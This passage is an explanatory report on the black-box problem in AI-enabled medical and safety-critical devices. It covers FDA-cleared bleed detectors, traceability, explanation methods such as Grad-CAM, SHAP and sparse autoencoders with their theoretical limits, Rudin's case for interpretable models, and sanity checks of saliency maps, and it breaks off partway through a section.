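# The black-box problem in safety-critical AI: explaining actions, finding bias and diagnosing malfunctions in regulated devices

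## The black-box problem and the devices it affects

People can see the inputs and outputs of a black-box machine-learning model but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The black-box problem is the resulting difficulty of explaining what the model does. It becomes a concern for safety regulators when such a model performs part of the function of a product they oversee (an AI-enabled device), such as software that reads medical scans or a system that steers a car.

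One example is JLK-ICH, a program from the South Korean company JLK that detects bleeding inside the skull. A hospital forwards its CT scans of the head to JLK's servers, where a neural network analyses each one. If the network finds signs of a bleed, the system alerts a specialist's phone, on average about eleven seconds later, so that they can look at the case early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the product for sale on 3 January 2025. According to the company's figures in the clearance documents (FDA, 2025), JLK trained the network on 28,924 scans, half of them with bleeds, from hospitals in the United States, Brazil, South Korea and elsewhere, and then tested it on 376 new ones. The network detected 183 of 188 bleeds, a sensitivity of 97.3%, and raised a false alarm on four of the 188 scans without a bleed.

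People who use, buy or investigate a device like this may need to explain its actions, find bias in it and diagnose its malfunctions.

Explaining an action means saying why the network flagged a particular scan. JLK-ICH does not help the specialist with this, because it does not mark the suspected bleed on the image. It leaves the mark out because of its legal category. The US regulation for triage software, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers devices that do not direct the user to a specific location in the image, and software that does falls under a different regulation. The specialist therefore has to search the scan. Finding a bleed confirms the alert but does not show whether the network responded to the bleed or to something else in the image that tends to accompany one.

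A subgroup audit looks for bias by comparing a network's error rates across groups of people or conditions. In JLK's audit, sensitivity to bleeds was 99% in non-Hispanic white patients and 90% in Black patients. The figure for Black patients is based on few cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 100%, so chance could account for the gap. The test set held only eight scans from Asian and Pacific Islander patients and only three epidural bleeds. Size mattered too, since four of the five missed bleeds measured less than one millilitre. JLK's tables each split the cases by only one variable, so they do not show whether the bleeds missed in Black patients were also the small ones.

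Diagnosing a malfunction means finding out what went wrong in those five scans. A thin layer of blood may have blurred into the bone beside it, the patient may have moved, part of the image may never have reached the server, or the training data may have held too few bleeds of that shape. These problems need different remedies, such as new training data or a repaired network connection, so knowing that the device missed a bleed is not enough to fix it.

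### How a trained network differs from written software

A programmer writing a bleed detector by hand might start from the fact that fresh blood usually looks brighter than brain tissue on CT. The program could find every region inside the skull above a certain brightness and raise an alert for any larger than one millilitre. If it missed a bleed of 0.8 millilitres, an engineer could identify the line of code responsible.

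A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. In a device that analyzes scans, the first layer takes in the brightness of the image's pixels and the last produces a score. The device sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It usually starts them at random, runs labelled scans through the network and measures how far the scores are from the labels. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions the error is small, and what the network has learned is stored in the final values of its weights, which often number in the millions.

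People contribute to this by providing examples. Aidoc, an Israeli company, makes triage software for brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery). In the summary that FDA (2026) released with the software's clearance, the company describes people tagging the critical findings on every CT scan in the training set. Nobody has to write down what an aneurysm looks like during that process.

The manufacturer can print out every weight and read the code that applies them, but it cannot say what a given weight is for. The same weights contribute to the score of every scan, and none of them stands for "blood" or "bone" the way a named variable in a written program does.

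### Why this breaks traceability

Safety engineering requires knowing what each part of a system is for. Engineers usually establish this through traceability, which means documenting the links from every hazard to the requirement that guards against it, from the requirement to the design, and from the design to the test. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) outlines a chain that runs from a numbered hazard to a numbered software requirement, a design specification, and unit, integration and system tests.

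One hazard of an infusion pump is an overdose after a nurse mistypes the rate. The requirement is that the pump refuse any rate above the drug's limit. The design specifies a function that compares the entered rate with that limit, and the tests try rates just below and just above it. If a patient later receives an overdose, an investigator can trace back from the event to the test that should have caught the problem, then to the function and the requirement, and find the step that failed or was missing.

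Regulated industries treat traceability as an obligation. According to *ReqToCode* (2026), a software engineering paper, the main standards (ISO 26262 for cars, IEC 62304 for medical devices and DO-178C for aircraft) all call for every requirement to be traceable to its implementation and verification. The regulation for triage software also requires makers to prepare a traceability analysis.

The maker of a neural network can still name the hazard (a missed bleed), write a requirement (a minimum sensitivity) and test the whole system against it. But the maker cannot trace the requirement to a specific part of the design, because the design consists of weights and no identifiable portion of them implements "detect bleeding under the skull". *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a machine-learning model cannot meet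 the traceability objectives of DO-178C. To work around this, it treats the model as a set of low-level requirements and confines it to Level D, the category for software whose failure has only minor effects, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply.

Another aviation paper, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), attributes the problem to the link between requirement and implementation, which used to be deterministic and becomes statistical. A network with frozen weights ordinarily gives the same scan the same score every time, so it is as repeatable as written code. The link is statistical because the network meets the requirement for a proportion of patients, with no guarantee for any individual patient.

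A second bleed detector is Scaida BrainCT-ICH, from the Canadian company mlHealth 360. In the summary that FDA (2025) published when it cleared the device that November, the company reports that the software passed all of its verification tests. In the performance study, the software detected 86.7% of bleeds, missing about 25 of 188. This still met the target set in advance, a confidence interval with its lower end above 80%. A missed bleed may therefore correspond to no failed test and breach no requirement, even though it is an error for the patient. Engineers can still trace faults in the ordinary code that receives the images and passes on the result, but not inside the network.

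### Three sources of opacity

Factors besides the model's size and structure also keep people from seeing what a device did. Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), which discusses systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, separates deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and opacity that comes from the complexity of machine learning itself. For regulated devices, it helps to retain secrecy and complexity from that list and add the absence of records.

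Complexity is the problem of the previous pages: even someone with full access to the weights cannot read reasons off them.

Trade secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing the weights, the training data and the design, whether or not they could understand them. JLK's public summary describes the technical implementation of both its product and the older product listed beside it as "Artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images". FDA's reviewers get more information than the public, because the regulation requires makers of triage software to describe their algorithms in detail, including each major component and any known limitations.

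Missing records are the most mundane of the three. To investigate a missed bleed months later, an investigator has to know which version of the software ran, which images it received, what score it gave and whether an alert appeared on screen. Scaida BrainCT-ICH has no user interface, so it returns its finding to another company's worklist program, and the user decides whether to display it. Unless one of these systems stored the details, the investigator cannot tell whether the network missed the bleed or nobody saw the alert.

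Interpretability is the general name for methods that aim to show what a model computes or why it gave an output. These methods address complexity. Disclosure rules address secrecy, because interpretability does not give outsiders access to a company's files. Some interpretability methods, however, need only the ability to feed inputs to a model and observe the outputs, so an outsider with that much access could use them without seeing the weights. Logging addresses missing records, because interpretability cannot recover a scan or a software version that nobody kept.

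### What makes a product a regulated device

Under US law a medical device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Software can qualify on its own, although Congress has excluded certain functions. The definition depends on intended use, not technology, so the same image-recognition network is a device if its maker offers it for finding bleeds but not if its maker offers it for sorting photographs.

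Such a product may need premarket review, in which the regulator assesses the maker's evidence before the product goes on sale. The amount of evidence required depends on risk. The United States sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence medical devices* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches these classes to three routes to market.

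The 510(k) route is mostly for class II devices. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate for JLK-ICH was Viz ICH, an earlier bleed detector from Viz.ai. The comparison covered intended use, technology and performance, including the time each product took to send an alert.

De Novo is the route for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. If FDA grants the request, it creates a device type with rules, called special controls, that later products of that type must also meet. Those later products can then use the 510(k) route. For example, the special controls for triage software require enough test cases from important patient groups to estimate performance in each. In 2026, FDA's order *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*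 created another such type in class II, for software that takes measurements from medical images and comes with a predetermined change control plan, which describes updates the maker may later carry out without a new submission.

Premarket approval (PMA) is for class III devices. The maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, generally with clinical data; equivalence to an older product is not enough.

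Europe has no single regulator that reviews medical devices as FDA does. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers certify most class I products themselves, while a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, examines the evidence for the higher classes. A maker that passes puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it across the Union. Zhang and colleagues explain that software that informs diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa and moves up to IIb or III as the harm from a wrong decision grows. Many products go through both the US and European systems. For example, Aidoc's own bleed detector has both FDA clearance and a CE mark, according to its model card (a standard description of a model), which the health-data standards body HL7 reproduces.

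Regulators review a device before sale, when it has been used on few patients. Postmarket surveillance is the collection of evidence after the device goes on sale, through reports of adverse events, complaints and recalls. In its clearance letter to JLK, FDA reminds the company that it must report adverse events and take corrective action when problems appear.

In 2026, FDA turned down a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. The dispute concerned how far surveillance could replace review (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice a change in performance because they look at the same images as the software. FDA answered that a patient's true condition may not be known until after an error has caused harm. When software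 flags a spot on a screening mammogram, for example, the doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the software was right.

### Fidelity and plausibility

When someone gives a doctor, a regulator or an accident investigator an explanation of a model's output as evidence, calling the explanation good can mean either of two things. It can refer to fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes, or to plausibility, which is how closely it matches what a human expert would expect, whether or not the model works that way.

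A network can label scans accurately without detecting the condition itself. For example, a hospital might scan its emergency patients on one machine, which prints a small letter in the corner of every image, and its routine patients on another, which does not. If bleeds were far more common among the emergency patients, a network trained on these scans could score well by detecting the letter. The letter would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the condition.

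Suppose the network flags a scan with a real bleed, and two methods each produce a saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which parts of the image most influenced the network's output. The first map highlights the bleed. A radiologist would find it convincing, but it is wrong because the network relied on the letter in the corner. The second map highlights that letter, so it represents the network faithfully even though it looks like a fault in the method.

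The radiologist can judge only the maps' plausibility by looking at them. Changing the scan and running it again gives evidence about their fidelity. If erasing the letter removes the alert but erasing the bleed does not, the network was relying on the letter.

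## How explanation methods work and what theory says of their limits

Explanation methods point to what a network may have relied on, such as a letter printed on a scan. Once someone suspects the letter, they can test it by erasing it and running the scan again. A post hoc explanation is produced by applying a separate procedure to a finished model. People can read an inherently interpretable model directly, without such a procedure. Theorists have found hard limits on some post hoc explanations, and researchers disagree about whether high-stakes products should use readable models instead.

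### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

A gradient saliency map shows how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A program calculates the partial derivative of the score with respect to each pixel and colours the pixel by the size of that derivative. Training uses much the same calculation, applied to weights instead of pixels.

A derivative describes only very small changes. If a large bleed has already pushed the score close to its maximum, making one pixel a little brighter barely changes it, and the map may be pale where the bleed is. Pixel-level maps can also fail to distinguish between possible answers. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried a sharpened variant called guided backpropagation on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical.

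Their own method, Grad-CAM, starts deeper in the network. Image networks often contain convolutional layers, in which small filters slide over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. In the last of these layers the grids are coarse, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they discuss, but the filters respond to larger things such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM combines the grids in two steps:

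αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the network's score for the answer being explained, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The first line gives each feature map a weight equal to the average effect on the score of slightly raising one of its cells. The second line multiplies the maps by their weights, adds them up and replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they hold the values 4 and 1 gets 1.8 and appears bright. A cell where they hold 0 and 5 gets −1, which is replaced with zero, so it stays dark. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the scan and overlays it as a heatmap.

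The zeros hide whatever counted against the answer, and the grid limits the detail. On an image 24 centimetres across, each of the 14 cells in a row covers about 17 millimetres, which is wider than a round one-millilitre bleed. Occlusion, an older and slower technique, doesn't use derivatives. A program covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops.

Even a sharp saliency map does not show what the network does with the region it highlights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Rudin also objects to the habit of publishing only the map for the correct answer, because readers then cannot see that the map for a wrong answer would look the same.

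### Shapley values

Many clinical models work from a list of measurements instead of an image. A common feature attribution method for these models is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one patient and a baseline output, and divides it among the inputs.

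A risk score might use two findings, a fast pulse and a raised level of lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Suppose the score is 0.10 with neither finding, 0.30 with raised lactate alone, 0.20 with a fast pulse alone and 0.60 with both. For a patient with both, the score rises by 0.50, which has to be divided between the two findings.

If lactate comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30 and earns 0.20. The pulse then takes the score to 0.60 and earns 0.30. If the pulse comes first, it earns 0.10 and lactate earns the remaining 0.40. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which gives lactate 0.30 and the pulse 0.20. For any number of inputs the formula is:

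φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. S contains s inputs, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee justify this choice with a uniqueness proof. Among methods that add up a number for each input, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the shares and the baseline add up to the model's output; an absent input gets a share of zero; and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its share does not fall. These properties are rules for dividing credit fairly, and none of them concerns how the output would change if an input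 changed.

If this patient's lactate returned to normal while the pulse stayed fast, the score would drop from 0.60 to 0.20. That fall of 0.40 is larger than lactate's share of 0.30, and a clinician is likely to care about the difference. The numbers differ because 0.20 of the rise appears only when both findings are present. The method gives half of that to each finding, but removing either one removes all of it.

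Nobody can correct for this from the shares alone, because very different models produce the same ones.

| Model | Neither | Lactate only | Pulse only | Both | Shares (lactate, pulse) | Score if lactate returns to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30, 0.20 | falls by 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30, 0.20 | falls by 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30, 0.20 | rises by 0.10 |

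Model C is medically odd, but training can still produce such a model. All three rows describe the score, not the patient. A drug that lowers lactate would lower model A's score whether or not it lowered the risk of death. In their guide for clinical researchers, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise explain that SHAP values reflect associations the model has learned, and that a feature with a high value may be a stand-in for an unmeasured cause.

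Defining a "missing" input is also difficult. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP averages the score over values the missing input could take. Lundberg and Lee's definition of this average accounts for correlations between inputs, but they often assume independence to simplify the computation. Both approaches reduce fidelity. Suppose that raised lactate and a fast pulse nearly always occur together. If the software assumes independence, it scores imaginary patients with high lactate and a normal pulse, a combination that is rare in the model's training data. If it accounts for the correlation, the pulse can receive credit even when the model ignores it, because learning that the pulse is fast makes high lactate more likely and so raises the expected score.

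Calculating Shapley values exactly can take too much computation, since even twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually samples them. A related method, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of one case and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. For images, it makes the copies by switching whole patches on and off. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with one particular choice of weights, this kind of fit yields the Shapley values.

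### The impossibility theorem

The models in the table have identical attributions but respond differently to the same change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), proves that this problem is general.

The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The method must also be linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one. The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, one flexible enough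 to bend in many places, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, someone who uses the attributions to decide whether a model's score rises with lactate around this patient's value may do no better than guessing. Any rule for reading the attributions that catches more of the models where the score does rise also raises at least as many false alarms. This is because a flexible model can change its behaviour near the patient and compensate elsewhere, so that the attributions stay the same. Model C is a small example, compensating with higher scores for each finding alone.

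In a safety case, a manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the mathematics of SHAP alone to prove that the network would ignore a change to the letter in the corner, even if the letter's share is near zero. The mathematics also does not guarantee that the shares show which change would reverse a result.

The theorem shows that attributions can mislead for some models in a class, so it does not establish that they mislead for every network a company trains. Experiments are needed to find out how often they do. The theorem also does not apply to simple linear models. If the inputs to such a model are independent, an input's share is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, and the weight gives the response to any change. For extremely small changes, the gradient gives the correct answer by definition. An investigator can also test the model directly, by setting lactate to normal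 and running it again. Repeated runs are better once someone has a definite question, but attributions may still help in choosing what to test, since a scan has far more possible alterations than anyone could try.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions in which one group of inputs is correlated. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs. In the lactate example, a group attribution would assign 0.50 to the two findings jointly, without splitting it between them.

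### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a minimally changed input that would have flipped the output. In Rudin's example, a bank refused a loan application but would have granted it if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the input closest to the original that crosses the decision threshold.

If the risk score triggers an alert at 0.50, either normal lactate or a normal pulse would have prevented the alert, because the score would have been 0.20 or 0.30 respectively. Anyone can confirm these counterfactuals by running the model, which gives them a kind of fidelity that attributions lack. However, each counterfactual covers only one alternative, and which one counts as "minimal" depends on how many heartbeats per minute the designer treats as equal to one unit of lactate.

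Rudin raises a different objection, that the smallest change may differ from person to person and that doctors often know things that are not in the database. If a doctor knows that a drug is speeding up the patient's pulse, a counterfactual does not help the doctor decide how far to discount the score.

The smallest change to an image that flips a network's output is often a set of scattered pixel adjustments too faint to see. Developers therefore use a second network that generates realistic images, and search only among the images it can produce. The explanation depends on that second network as well. Researchers have nevertheless used such images to audit models that classify skin lesions.

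### Concepts and sparse autoencoders

Concept-based explanations describe a network's behavior in terms that a specialist uses instead of pixels. To test whether a bleed detector responds to skull fractures, a researcher runs scans with and without fractures through the network and records the activity in one layer. Each scan produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researcher then fits a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is the concept activation vector for "fracture". If a small step in that direction raises the bleed score on most scans, the network is sensitive to whatever the vector represents.

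The vector may represent more than the researcher intended. If most of the fracture scans came from the emergency scanner that prints a letter in the corner, the vector will represent both the fractures and the letter. The method also tests only the concepts someone thought of. A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the network. One part predicts named findings, and a second part computes the output from those findings alone. A doctor can correct a wrong finding and see how the output changes, but someone first has to label the training scans for every finding.

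Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity to find which components compute what, can start without a list of concepts. Its practitioners quickly run into the difficulty that one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first in a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

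z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

Here h is the original activity, z is the longer list and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from z. The W and b terms are learned numbers, while f and g are fixed functions. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most entries in z at zero. Each entry is called a "feature". Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and they can turn it up or down to see whether the output changes. Without this second step, they know only what the feature accompanies, not whether the network uses it.

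An early application to language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), describes the goal of listing all of a model's features and so guaranteeing that it will not behave dangerously. Such a list could give safety engineers some of the traceability that neural networks lack.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tried the technique on 909,873 CT and MRI images. They trained autoencoders on the internal activity of two existing image networks, the biomedical model BiomedParse and the general model DINOv3. A vision-language model wrote a description for each of the 100 most coherent features from each network. A separate run of the same model then had to pick the right description for each feature out of five. It succeeded for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70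 of BiomedParse's, where guessing would give 20. The descriptions covered things like body region and imaging plane. No radiologist checked them, and the features tested were the most coherent out of thousands.

A complete and dependable list of the features a model uses is much further off. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activity from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activity but should not be treated as the set the model "truly" uses. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still treats this instability as an unsolved problem and traces it partly to design choices, such as allowing features to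 take only positive values.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder can recover the true features when very few are active at once. When more are active, some features shrink or vanish. The usual quality scores may also be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with part of their weights frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones on a test of how well five features together predict a label. An investigator who named a feature "subdural blood" in one autoencoder would want to check whether a second training run finds it too.

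### Networks with equal test scores

The bleed detector, too, depends on random starting values. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models can work differently inside, and the differences may stay hidden until conditions change.

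Their first medical case was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They ran its final stage of training ten times, changing only the random starting values. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. The ten networks had similar AUCs on the standard test set of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from training, their AUCs varied by more than the smaller sample could easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave equally reliable probabilities on every familiar camera but differed clearly in reliability on the new one.

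D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten networks that classify skin conditions. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance for type IV on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale (p = 0.03, 798 images), but chance could reasonably explain it for type II (p = 0.29). They call these results exploratory, and one low p-value among several comparisons is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a subgroup audit of one network does not apply to another from the same training process.

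A test on language models comes closer to showing how models differ in what they rely on. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to judge how similar two sentences are, and all did about equally well on the standard test. They measured how closely each model's association of professions with women or men followed US employment statistics, and the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied heavily on a gender shortcut and others much less.

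Shortcuts are usually attributed to training data that reward reliance on the wrong feature. In one skin-lesion dataset, doctors had drawn in ink around lesions they thought were cancerous, so training rewarded networks that used the ink to predict the label. With underspecification, the training data fit several different networks equally well, and an arbitrary choice determines which one results. If a manufacturer retrains a cleared product, an explanation or audit of the old network is therefore weak evidence about the new one, even if their test scores match. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour the application needs, with separate results for each group, data from new equipment and pairs of inputs that differ in one respect.

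### Rudin's argument and the asthma rule

Rudin argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple enough for people to understand. Rudin calls this collection of good models the Rashomon set and uses it to explain why accurate interpretable models might exist in many fields. The argument concerns only how likely such a model is to exist, so someone still has to find it.

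Rudin also argues against explaining black boxes after the fact. An explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. It can also match the model's outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, might not use race, yet an explanation based on race could reproduce its scores fairly well because race correlates with age and criminal record in the data. When something goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot both the original model and the one that explains it.

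These objections apply most strongly to explanations that imitate the whole model. A gradient or a counterfactual can be exactly true of the model, but it describes little of the model's behavior.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful measurements. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in data from Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers to report how well interpretable alternatives perform.

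The best-known medical example began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. But a rule-learning program trained on the same problem produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

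In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. The project's researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned it too. They knew ways to repair this fault but could not tell what similar faults the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

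Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 measurements, with a kind of model called a GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For this task, the left side is the logarithm of the predicted odds of death. The model starts from a constant and adds one term for each measurement, plus terms for selected pairs. A doctor can view each single term as a curve and each pair term as a heatmap. A GA2M can show the joint effect of two findings as a separate term, whereas a Shapley value splits it between them. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs.

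One of the curves again showed asthma as protective. A doctor could delete that curve or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, probably for the same reason, which had gone unnoticed in the original project. The strange shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for "normal or not measured".

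Someone had to read the model and also know enough medicine to find the asthma curve suspicious. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the dangerous rule made the predictions more accurate.

On this dataset, the readable model was no less accurate than two that are hard to read. The GA2M reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. On a second task, predicting which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it tied with boosted trees at 0.783.

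### The cost on images

A GA2M is readable because inputs such as age and asthma mean something by themselves. A curve for each pixel of an image would explain nothing, because a single pixel's brightness has no such meaning. Rudin accepts that deep networks have large advantages on images and that interpretability is harder to define there. The usual objection to requiring readable models builds on this point, arguing that a readable bleed detector might miss more bleeds.

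Rudin's answer is the prototype network. During training, an added layer picks out parts of training images as typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. To classify a new image, the network finds the parts that most resemble its prototypes and adds up the similarities. The explanation is not post hoc, because these comparisons are the computation that produces the classification. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see that it matched two patches without knowing whether colour, texture or outline made them similar.

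Other designs have measurably reduced accuracy. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, required developers to rebuild the end of the network so that the heatmap followed directly from how the network computed its score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that this change raised one standard network's error rate on everyday photographs from 30.4% to 33.4%. That comparison is ten years old, and developers have long since built better networks than the one it used.

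Wesp and colleagues (2026) give newer figures for a slightly different measure. They replaced the internal activity of the two image networks with sparse features and tested how well simple classifiers could still identify anatomy. With the best sparse features, AUC fell from 0.907 to about 0.82 for BiomedParse (90.2% of the original) and from 0.912 to about 0.85 for DINOv3 (93.0%). These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The dataset excluded scans with disease, so the results do not show how much performance a diagnostic product would lose if it were made readable.

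Showing that a readable design is less accurate would require a comparison on the diagnostic task itself, and small differences would matter. If a readable design lowered the sensitivity of JLK's bleed detector by three percentage points, the device would miss five or six more of the 188 bleeds in its test set, roughly doubling its misses.

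## Laboratory tests of explanations against known answers

Nobody can determine the true reason for an alert by reading a network's weights, so there is usually nothing to check an explanation against. Researchers therefore create cases where they already know part of the answer. They scramble a network's weights, which should change any explanation that depends on them, or they train a network to rely on a mark added to the images and check whether the explanation reveals it. Both methods test fidelity, whereas comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of the disease tests plausibility, because the outlines show where the disease is, not what the network used.

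### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a network that recognises objects in everyday photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers. They began with the layers nearest the output and worked back in 17 steps, until nothing the network had learned was left. At each step they made new saliency maps for the same photographs and compared them with the maps from the intact network. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

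Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a sharpened variant of the gradient map, produced almost the same picture however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. An engineer could not use either guided method to debug a network, because a working network and a randomized one produce almost the same map.

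The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Once they had randomized the top layers, the signed values in the new map had almost no correlation with those in the original. But in the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after they had randomized several more layers. The method multiplies a gradient by the pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

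In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. The network was large enough to memorise them, so it matched more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. This matters for medical scans because the rim of a bleed is an edge, so a heatmap could trace it neatly and still carry no information about the network.

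Later work has made the verdict on individual methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object and trained the network to classify only one of them, so the correct region to highlight was known. Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation check on these tasks, and the check gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a map can change when the weights do and still be useless for its intended purpose.

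### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021; journal version 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from Stanford. Other radiologists independently outlined the same findings so that the heatmaps' scores could be compared with a human score.

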